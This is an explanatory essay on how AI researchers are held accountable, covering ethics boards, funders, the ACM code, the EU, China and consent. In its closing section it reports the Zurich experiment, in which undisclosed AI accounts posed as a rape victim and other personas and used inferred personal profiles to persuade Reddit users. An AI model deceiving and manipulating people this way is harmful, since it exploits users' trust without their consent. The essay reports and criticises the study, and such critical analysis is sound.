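# How AI researchers justify their work and open it to outside oversight

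## What accountability means for an AI researcher

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) collect data, train models and publish papers, and other people use what they release. Accountability in AI research consists of the arrangements that require researchers to explain that work to others, answer questions about it and face consequences if their answers fall short. Researchers may have to answer to a university committee, a funder, an employer, a conference, a regulator or a court. Medical research has had such arrangements for decades, but many of those in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, are only a few years old. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, link these newer arrangements to how quickly the field's techniques went from academic curiosities to tools that affect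 daily life. They also found little agreement among researchers about their responsibilities.

In a hypothetical project, four university researchers build a model that clones the voices of people who are losing their speech, so that their speaking devices can sound like them. Fraudsters could use the same model to impersonate people over the phone.

The group is doing dual-use research, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model or finding to cause harm. It does not include accidents, such as a device garbling a patient's request for medicine, or cases where a model acts against its developer's intent. Ashurst and colleagues consider dual use pressing in machine learning because so many of the field's advances are general methods that suit a wide range of tasks.

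### Bovens's definition, applied to one paper

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) wanted a way to establish whether a European Union agency was accountable to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what he or she did. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

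Suppose the four researchers submit a paper on their model to a conference. The paper is their account of how they recorded the speakers, how they trained the model and how closely listeners thought the copy matched the original. Bovens expects an account to give reasons as well as facts and to address a particular forum, so a press release would not count. One reviewer asks whether the speakers knew that strangers might download a model trained on their recordings. Another asks why the researchers tested a dozen voices but wrote as if the method worked for everyone. The researchers reply, and the conference's chairs pass judgement by accepting the paper, rejecting it or asking for changes.

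A rejection is already a consequence, since it delays the group's work by months. If the researchers had invented their data, the conference could also censure or ban them. Bovens cares that consequences are possible, even if nobody imposes them, because without that possibility the researchers would only be handing over information. He also counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and allows for one body to expose a fault and another to act on it. For example, a reviewer with no power to dismiss anyone might spot fabricated results, and the university could then dismiss the researchers responsible.

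So an ordinary paper goes through every stage. But the reviewers examine only a text, over a few weeks, before publication. If a fraud ring starts using the model two years later, the committee that accepted the paper will have moved on to other conferences. The expectation of scrutiny partly makes up for this. Bovens observes that actors who expect a hostile judgement adjust their conduct beforehand, so a group that expects a question about consent will probably write a better consent form.

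### What accountability is not

Transparency is the idea people most often confuse with accountability. If the four researchers put their paper, code and training data online, anyone can inspect the material, but nobody has to, and the researchers don't have to answer emails about it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it gives forums information. He also separates accountability from consultation. Asking patients what they want from a cloned voice may greatly improve the project, but the patients are giving advice on a plan and have no say over what happens to researchers who ignore their advice. Control is broader than accountability, because a supervisor can order the group to delete a dataset without hearing any justification for its conduct.

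Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, doesn't require a forum. One of the four may feel guilty about the fraud her model made possible without anyone else knowing. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) write in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." A person can also be accountable for an outcome without being morally to blame, as under strict liability, a legal rule that makes someone pay for damage without proof of fault. Legal liability is accountability in which the forum is a court and the standard is law. Much conduct that a reviewer or an ethics board would object to is legal.

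The word "accountability" also causes confusion because it sounds good. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise people and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. He cites a survey of bills before the United States Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title. Most hardly used the word again, let alone defined it. Similarly, Novelli and colleagues note that writers on AI policy often treat accountability as a general principle or a quality that systems should have, with no concrete legal mechanism behind it. When a laboratory calls itself accountable, it is therefore useful to ask which forum can call it to account.

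### A checklist for finding what is missing

Novelli and colleagues break an accountability arrangement into seven features, each with its own question. In their example, a bank uses AI to decide on a loan and answers to the customer for its credit-scoring algorithm. The customer objects that the data are discriminatory and asks for an explanation, and the bank may have to revise its decision. The list can also be used to test arrangements that sound alike. The comparison below applies it to a university ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people before it starts, and to an imaginary company's online pledge to release its voice models responsibly.

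| Feature | Ethics board reviewing the voice recordings | Pledge on a company website |
|---|---|---|
| Context: what is it for? | Research on people | AI development in general |
| Range: about what? | Consent and risks to the speakers | Unclear |
| Agent: who answers? | The lead researcher | "The company" |
| Forum: to whom? | The board | Nobody |
| Standard: according to what? | Written criteria for approval | The word "responsibly" |
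| Process: how? | Application, questions, decision | None |
| Implications: what follows? | Without approval the study cannot start | Embarrassment, perhaps |

The pledge has no forum, so it also fails most of the lower rows. The board has an entry in every row, but its range covers only the safety of the speakers and omits the people whom fraudsters might later telephone, which shows that a complete arrangement can still address the wrong thing. The board also fits Bovens's account awkwardly, because his forums review past conduct, though he accepts that a forum may demand a justification in advance and block a decision. It fits more easily with Novelli and colleagues, who recognise a proactive form of accountability that works through standards and checks before anything goes wrong.

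They add three conditions, without which the seven features provide little accountability. The actor must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the actor, and the arrangement must limit the actor's power. A company that shows documents to an outside critic as a favour, and can stop whenever it likes, meets none of these conditions securely. The conditions also apply to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

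The agent row is hard to fill in for AI because so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The contributors to a fraudulent call include the four researchers, whoever wrote the software they built on, the site that hosts the model and the caller. A forum can treat the university as a single actor, go to the head of the group, hold each member answerable for everything, or work out who did what. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but it takes the most work. He also describes a problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria. Novelli and colleagues warn that handling these two problems badly leads either to gaps, where nobody answers, or to surpluses, where procedures pile up. For example, the voice-cloning group might have both at once if it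 fills in three forms about data storage and none about telephone fraud.

### Harm from the process and harm from the results

Ashurst and colleagues explain why that could happen. They sort the ethics of machine-learning research into research integrity (honest data, reproducible findings, frank limitations), harm caused by the research process, and the downstream consequences of using the results. The process can harm the people whom researchers study or whose data they use, the workers who label data, and bystanders, such as other road users when a team tests a self-driving car in traffic. In the voice-cloning project, this harm could be a leak of patients' recordings, or a speaker feeling unable to refuse. Harm from the results comes later and affects people who never took part in any study, such as the pensioner who sends money to a cloned voice.

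Research can harm its subjects, and its later use can harm other people. Measures against one of these harms can do nothing about the other, or make it worse. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a technique that protects research subjects' privacy and so makes possible a study whose later use invades everyone else's privacy.

Institutions have more settled ways of protecting research subjects than of preventing harm from research results. In the United States, the Common Rule, a regulation first issued in 1981, makes approval by an institutional review board, the American name for an ethics board, a condition of federally funded research on human subjects. The criteria include informed consent, risks to subjects and fair selection of subjects. In 2022 Ashurst and colleagues found that measures to address harm from results, such as impact statements (the parts of papers that discuss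 possible effects on society), had not spread widely, and that researchers disagreed over how the measures should work and whether they would help.

One argument against simply assigning the missing duty to researchers is that other people decide how to use a result, often years later. Ashurst and colleagues also caution against making scientists compensate for the absence of laws on deployed systems. They suggest that researchers' responsibility might increase with how close the work is to practical use and how much it makes new applications possible. A researcher who proves a theorem about learning rates would then have little responsibility. A voice-cloning model that runs on a laptop is very close to practical use, although how much it makes newly possible depends on what fraudsters can already get.

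### Where the duties come from

A researcher's duty to account for their work can come from the law, a funding or employment contract, a publication venue's rules or a professional code. These sources differ mainly in whom they bind.

Law applies whether or not the researcher has agreed to anything, but the European Union's AI Act exempts most research. Under Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. European data-protection law still applies, so a group working in the EU must handle its speakers' recordings lawfully from the start. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles) adds that all research should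 follow recognised ethical and professional standards, so it supplies a standard but no forum on the seven-feature checklist.

Companies that sell models face much more accountability. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's capacity is modest, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

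Contracts bind the people and institutions that sign them. A funder can require an ethics board's approval or an impact statement before it pays, and an employer can set rules about what staff may study and publish. Professional codes bind members, and venue rules apply to authors who submit work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, for example, has its own Code of Ethics.

The best-known code of ethics in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society that adopted the current version in June 2018. ACM (2018) defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and tells members to avoid it. Members who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as possible. Those who intend harm must ensure it is ethically justified, though the principle does not require them to convince an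 outsider. Members must also report signs of risk, and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

The Code singles out machine learning in its guidance on risk evaluation, where members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them often as people use it, or not deploy it. They should explicitly consider the public good at every stage of their work, including research. When misuse is predictable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". This passage is the most relevant to the voice-cloning group, since telephone fraud is certainly predictable. But "may" leaves the decision to the researchers, and two conscientious members could reach opposite conclusions without either breaching the Code. ACM itself says that the Code is not an algorithm for solving ethical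 problems.

Under the 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedures, individuals could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. If the chair of the ethics committee took up the complaint, a preliminary inquiry followed. If the chair then found a violation and the member disputed the remedy, the case could go to a hearing before either a panel of three or ACM's Council, where any finding needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing. Sanctioned people now have 30 days to appeal to ACM's Appeals Committee with new material or other substantive information.

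Few cases get that far. An article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported in early 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under the Code, of which two to five fell within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, so this is roughly one complaint a year for every 10,000 to 20,000 members. ACM also received about 100 complaints a year about publications, such as plagiarism complaints, of which some 35 were actionable. The low number of complaints under the Code might reflect good conduct, but it might equally mean that people do not think of the Code as enforceable. Outsiders can hardly tell which, because ACM shared most outcomes only with those who needed to know. The 180-day limit also makes it hard to address misuse,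 since people may start using a published model for fraud long after the researchers decided to release it, and a later complaint goes forward only if the chair agrees.

### Who has to answer to whom

The table compares these forums for three kinds of researcher. Here, an independent researcher is someone who works without the backing of a university or company.

| Forum | What it can ask | What it can do | University researcher | Company researcher | Independent researcher |
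|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | How participants consent, what risks they run | Refuse approval | Yes, for research on people | If the company has one | Rarely |
| Funder | Purpose and likely effects of the work | Refuse or restrict money | Yes | Seldom, since the employer pays | Only with a grant |
| Employer | Anything about the work | Censure, restrict, dismiss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conference or journal | Data, code, limitations, possible harms | Reject, censure, ban | On submission | On submission, if the employer allows it | On submission |
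| Professional society such as ACM | A response to a complaint | Admonish, bar, expel | Members | Members | Members |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Information, access to the model | Restrict access to the model, fine | Exempt for pure research | Yes, if the company provides a general-purpose model in the EU | Largely exempt |
| Courts and data-protection authorities | Evidence that the conduct was lawful | Fines, damages, orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
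| Press, public and other researchers | Anything, with no right to a reply | Damage a reputation, call for a retraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

University researchers answer to the most forums, though most of these examine the study and few examine how its results are used. Company researchers are held accountable almost entirely through their employer, which may have a commercial interest in the outcome. Some companies have set up their own forums. Ashurst and colleagues mention a research ethics review system at Microsoft that dates from 2013. Regulators deal with the company, so an individual scientist may never face questions from anyone outside it.

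An independent researcher answers to hardly anyone. Someone who trains a voice-cloning model at home and uploads it doesn't need a board's approval, a grant or an employer's consent, and doesn't have to present at a conference or join ACM. According to INNOQ's summary of Article 2, the AI Act excludes personal non-professional use as well as scientific research. That leaves public criticism, which the researcher can ignore, and the courts. A fraud victim who sued would first have to find out whose model the scam caller had used, then show that publishing it broke the law.

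## Justifying a project before it starts

Before the voice-cloning group has recorded anyone, it can easily change almost anything about the project. It could build a method that needs half an hour of scripted speech from a cooperating patient, instead of one that works from ten seconds of anyone's voicemail. Once the group has recorded its speakers, trained the model and drafted a paper, the same change would take months of work. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, therefore want researchers to consider ethical questions before they choose their data, models and evaluation methods. One scientist they interviewed had already collected the data and so could not act on a review panel's comments about data collection.

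Computer scientists seldom ask these questions unprompted. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 researchers at ten North American universities for *That's important, but*. All had built systems as part of their research, nine had released one to the public, and nine worked mainly on AI or related areas. They generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but rarely did so. Do and colleagues identified two main barriers, the lack of a formal method and academic rewards for fast progress and publications. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it cannot show how often researchers across the field consider consequences. The main finding is still believable, because the interviewers took care not to make anyone feel accused and people seldom understate their own conscientiousness.

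### What American ethics boards leave out

In the United States, the Common Rule discourages university ethics boards from asking whether a project could lead to telephone fraud. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board weighs the risks to a study's subjects against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes this clause to explain why the university set up a separate review.

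This makes the weighing of benefits and risks lopsided. A board can count the value of a better voice-cloning method in the study's favour, but it should not count fraud later committed with that method against the study. If the researchers used only public recordings, the board might not review the project at all. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's don't treat a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour.

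*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a document from the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports that boards commonly consider how research risks affect people and communities beyond the research subjects, although the regulations barely address them. That practice might protect a patient's family during the recordings, but it doesn't remove the instruction about long-range effects.

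There is a case for the instruction, since almost any finding could eventually hurt someone, and a board that could block studies over their possible effect on policy could also suppress unwelcome results. Congress has since tried to raise the question of societal effects through research funding instead. A 2022 law, in the U.S. Code section *Research ethics*, gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) until August 2024 to make applicants address ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or simply state that none are apparent. In late 2024, NSF was still collecting public comments on how to carry out the law. In July 2026 it proposed a general overhaul of its grant rules. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists changes to research security, publication and the oversight of awards among the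 most relevant. None of the changes it lists would put the 2022 requirement into effect, though the full draft contains others.

### Stanford's review, step by step

In 2020 Stanford began tying some of its own research money to a review of harm to society. The Ethics and Society Review works as follows:

1. Researchers attach a statement of a page or more to their grant application. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that apply these principles to their own project.
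2. The funder judges scientific merit as usual, and passes on only the proposals it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a nearby field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers never see the score, which the panel's chairs use to pick out proposals for discussion at a meeting.
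4. The researchers receive the comments. If the panel has little concern, it recommends funding straight away. Otherwise they must reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied or gives up.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

The organisers added the second part of the statement after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. The voice-cloning group would have to say what it will do differently, not just that fraudsters already have other tools. The organisers also ask applicants to imagine someone else building on the work, or a company copying it.

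The panel presses some teams harder than others. One team planned to analyse satellite and similar data for environmental purposes, and admitted that authoritarian states might use its models for surveillance. The team argued that the project added little risk because such states could already collect the data they needed. Panel members objected that merely naming malicious use "does not carry teeth", but passed the proposal without requiring a reply. Another team was developing a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. The panel asked how the design would hinder oppressive employers, and the team answered mainly with plans to protect its data. The team eventually promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper. This promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't bind an employer who bought the technology.

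### What changed as a result

In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a reply on all six large proposals and on ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project.

The panel raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed proposals. Researchers mentioned dual use in ten of their statements, and panel members brought it up in eight of their responses.

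Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who had not had to reply to the review would do so only if required. Of all respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those who had to reply. The sample was small, and Stanford University's 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%.

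Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change. One engineer studying well-being in buildings was considering making privacy the leading research question, and another researcher changed how the project dealt with local experts. Six were too early in their projects to point to changes but expected some, five saw none, and the last was the scientist who had already collected the data. So for many participants the review probably influenced how they thought about the project, and for fewer it influenced what they built.

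The evaluation also has no comparison group and no record of what participants thought beforehand. A few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The people who run the board wrote the study, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. Above all, the study measured what researchers said and planned, and could not measure whether anyone was safer.

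By November 2024 the board had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals for more than $67 million in research funding. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, whose grants depend on the review, told NSF that 80% of the projects raised a risk of bias and 61% a risk of deliberate misuse. In one project, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the board's instructions made them realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the board wanted them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the board, which began developing a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is good evidence that a prompt can reveal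 a danger that researchers had missed, but Stanford HAI gives no figures on how often researchers kept their promises.

Evidence for other early interventions is thinner. *EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model reads research proposals in the social sciences and humanities, lists ethical problems and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. The developers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write its own instructions for assessing fictional proposals, including a disclaimer that the report does not replace human oversight. Such a tool could help a researcher who has nobody to ask, but a plausible report on a fictional proposal doesn't show that a real team would change its plans. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) follows papers through resubmission after reviewers have raised ethical concerns, when researchers have already made most of the choices in a project.

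### Review by European funders

Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, must consider misuse whether or not their university has a board like Stanford's. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), they first complete a table of ethics issues, with categories for AI and potential misuse of results. If they answer "yes" to any question, they must describe the issue and how they will deal with it. For AI, EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) calls for a detailed risk assessment and mitigation plan where relevant, covering development, deployment and the period afterwards.

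According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts then screen the shortlisted proposals that staff haven't already cleared or sent directly to a fuller assessment. The experts read the whole proposal as well as the applicant's answers, so they may still raise misuse even if the applicant ticked "no" beside it. They can clear the project, clear it on conditions such as appointing an independent ethics adviser, or refer it for assessment if the issues are serious or complex. The University of Ljubljana's examples of such issues include potential misuse and AI that involves cooperation between people and machines, and the voice-cloning project could be referred on either ground.

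The assessment can add binding requirements to the grant agreement. If a project fails a second assessment, the EU cannot fund it. The Commission can also check and audit projects under way, and researchers must report substantial new ethics issues. This goes further than the Common Rule, but it still depends on applicants describing their plans candidly while they are seeking funding. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders' criteria tend to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to volunteer possible harms.

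Some funders also ask how a project will follow the principles of responsible innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out an influential four-part version in 2013. Anticipation means asking what could happen, and reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion brings other people into the discussion, and responsiveness means changing course because of what they say. Responsiveness is the hardest to fake, because the voice-cloning group could imagine the fraud, question its motives and consult patients, and still build exactly what it had planned.

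### Review before AI research in China

China legally requires ethics review of AI research that may pose ethical risks, whoever funds it. Ten government bodies issued the current measures in April 2026, with immediate effect. They cover research and development that may affect human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, research institutes and companies engaged in AI work must set up an ethics committee. Organisations without a suitable committee and researchers with no affiliation must use an outside service centre.

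The project leader submits the research plan, the sources of data and funding, an assessment of ethical risks with plans for prevention and emergencies, and a signed commitment. At least five committee members must attend an ordinary review. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has sufficient grounds, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days.

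Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems that integrate people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

A speaking device might fall into the first category because of what it does for the patient, but a tool for telephone fraud fits none of the three neatly. The group might also avoid the expert review if its project came under China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, because projects can skip that review where another regulatory process already includes ethical requirements. The required risk assessment covers the "expected application" of the technology, which a committee could take to mean only speaking devices.

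SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that the measures contain no separate penalties, so authorities must punish violations under existing laws on science, cybersecurity and data. There is little evidence yet of how the reviews work in practice. In May 2026 the government started a pilot programme in selected provinces to help organisations set up committees and explore building service centres, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

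| | Stanford | Horizon Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply? | Applicants to participating grant programmes | Applicants for EU research grants | Leaders of AI projects that may pose ethical risks |
| What brings closer scrutiny? | High concern among panel members | Serious or complex issues, including potential misuse | A place on the government's list |
| What follows a refusal? | The funder makes the final decision, and researchers can look for money elsewhere | No EU grant | No approval to start, with a short period for appeal |
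| What happens after approval? | A yearly update to the funder, which the organisers planned in 2021 | Possible checks, reviews and audits | Follow-up at least every 12 months as a rule, or every six for listed projects |

Outside China, company and independent researchers can avoid all of these reviews if they don't apply for the grants. Some companies have created their own reviews, and *Human participants in AI research* (2023) mentions a committee that Google DeepMind set up in 2019 and Microsoft's older programme. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy Stanford's method by requiring a team to complete a review before it can hire staff or interns. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that researchers without a review board ask someone outside the project to question the plan. An independent researcher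 could do that in an afternoon, though the outsider would have no power to insist on changes.

### Objections to early review

Do and colleagues point out that researchers can foresee some consequences they don't intend, although many doubt that they can predict what strangers will do with their results, and are sometimes right. All four members of the voice-cloning group, for example, can foresee telephone fraud, though none of them intends it. Stanford's panel also showed that readers from other disciplines can spot issues that a project's own researchers have missed. Neither Bernstein and colleagues nor Stanford HAI compares the panel's concerns with what happened afterwards, so their accounts don't show whether these are the issues that later cause harm.

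Bernstein and colleagues accept that a review board "will not be an oracle", and suggest that it could publicly acknowledge what it misses and consider how to do better. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, go further and propose a second review that looks back at the research. They argue that some researchers now treat advance approval as a box to tick before the real work. An engineer at Stanford similarly complained that the last round of questions was "busy work" that was never going to change the research design.

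The threat to academic freedom is a more serious objection, because a panel that can withhold money can also discourage unpopular questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere, but admit they would need to reconsider if such reviews became widespread. Seeking other funding doesn't help where the law requires approval. One of the engineers they interviewed argued that ethically troubling subjects are often the ones that most need study. Even so, 11 of the 16 interviewees thought the board should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and five of those wanted it to try hard to improve the proposal first. Although at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, the board rejected none in its first year. That is somewhat reassuring, but surveying applicants doesn't show how many proposals people decided not to write.

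Committees may also lack the knowledge to judge what they read. FASEB, a federation of American societies for biological research, told NSF that grant reviewers are chosen for their scientific knowledge and may not be able to assess social or security risks. It wanted a separate process for assessing those risks. Stanford HAI thought it would be quicker to add one or two suitable experts to the existing panels. Under either arrangement, reviewers may still ask misplaced questions. Stanford's panel once asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, and the researchers explained that communities near an ice sheet were not more affected by sea level changes than others. The panel accepted the explanation, but a committee required to complete every part of a form might still have insisted on an answer.

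Reviewers answer to few people. A medical researcher at Stanford noted that an ordinary ethics board would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, and doubted that the new board should have much power without facing similar consequences. The new board's panel consisted of academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation. For the voice-cloning project, nobody on such a panel would represent the people most likely to receive the fraudulent calls.

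### A justification for the voice-cloning project

The four researchers could make their case to a funder on one page. The numbers here are invented, but a real application should be just as specific.

> The project will let people who are losing their speech keep their own voice on a speaking device. It will have succeeded if most of the 30 patients in a trial prefer the cloned voice to a standard one. The group considered standard synthetic voices, which carry little risk of impersonation but sound like someone else, and phrases recorded in advance, which would limit patients to those phrases. A model that copies a voice from a few seconds of sound would help patients who can no longer record much, but it would also be ideal for fraudsters. The group will instead build a model that needs 30 minutes of set sentences, which will exclude some patients whose speech has already deteriorated.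 Fraudsters could still use the model to impersonate patients, or adapt it to copy people with many hours of speech online. Relatives who trust a familiar voice could lose money, as could customers of banks that identify callers by voice. Patients whose accents are missing from the training data may get a poor copy. The group does not yet know how much the model would add to the tools fraudsters already have, and will find out before deciding whether to release anything. A separate application to the ethics board covers the risks to the speakers. The group will suspend development and inform the funder if the model can produce a convincing copy from less than one minute of ordinary speech. It will end the project if the patients do not prefer the cloned voice. A speech therapist at another university, who has no stake in the project, will see the results of both tests and can ask the funder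 to stop payments.

A panel would probably start with the 30-minute requirement, because another team might be able to retrain the model to need much less. The group could reply that it will keep the training code private. The panel would then have to decide whether the extra protection was worth making the results harder for other scientists to check.

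## Answering for how the work is done

Suppose a funder accepts the voice-cloning group's application. Over the next year, the researchers will record patients, download existing speech data, perhaps play cloned voices to a bank's telephone system, and hand much of the programming to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The application describes what the group planned to do, but anyone who asks questions later will want to know what the group did. By then, nobody is likely to remember, for example, why a colleague dropped eleven recordings the previous March.

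Requirements differ between countries and institutions, but a careful group could work from the table below. A live system is one that people rely on while the researchers test it.

| Activity | Approval to get first | Record to keep | Who may ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording or testing people | An ethics board's approval, or its written exemption | Application, decision, consent forms, later changes | Board, participants, funder, publisher |
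| Using existing data about people | Often none from a board, though licences and data-protection law apply | Source, date, licence, reason for any missing consent | Data-protection authority, conference, people in the data |
| Testing a live system | The owner's permission, and a board's view on the people who run it | Permission, limits of the test, how to stop it | Owner, users, conference |
| Experimenting on an online community | An ethics board's approval and the moderators' permission | What members knew, what the researchers posted, how they explained it afterwards | Members, moderators, platform, board |
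| Delegating work to an AI agent | Usually none of its own, but the agent must stay within the other approvals | Instructions, permissions, actions, human checks | Co-authors, employer, conference |

### Consent and data

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what a study involves and what could go wrong. One general signature is not enough for the voice-cloning project, because a patient might let the group train a model on her recordings but not want strangers to download that model. The form should also give a deadline for withdrawing, since deleting a recording does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

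NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to follow their institution's procedures for research with participants. If none exist, they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by peers. Authors who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. The conference can investigate at any time, even after publication. It can then revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions.

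Researchers who study public posts seldom mention a review board in their papers. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that examined papers using Reddit data and found that only 13.9% mentioned a review board or similar. Papers that report approval can still draw objections. The same article describes a team that retracted a paper after extensive complaints, although the paper stated that it had ethical approval.

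Sometimes asking for consent would spoil a study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that before letting researchers go ahead without it, she would check that the risks are no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the loss of consent. The researchers must also explain themselves to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. For research within a community, Hurst would require permission from whoever is in charge, just as a researcher would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

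### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without participants' consent on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory, where paid participants know they are being observed.

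Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method. Software assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model the team had trained on comments that won deltas. Models wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, another model picked the best, and an account that did not disclose its use of AI posted it after a delay. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

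The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that remained on the forum. Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, against a human baseline of 3%. Profiling users to personalise replies was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, but it made almost no measurable difference.

The researchers first told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as a "disclosure step", and the moderators told users in late April. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

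The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In a comment quoted in The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), they said "an unaware setting was necessary" to test persuasion realistically, since people who use bots maliciously do not identify them. They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

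The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described a weaker form of review, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. In April 2024 the committee received one application for four studies of whether AI could reduce polarisation. It called the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university said that this advice was not legally binding, which means the committee could question the researchers and judge their plan but not stop them. The moderators also say that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments in their application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

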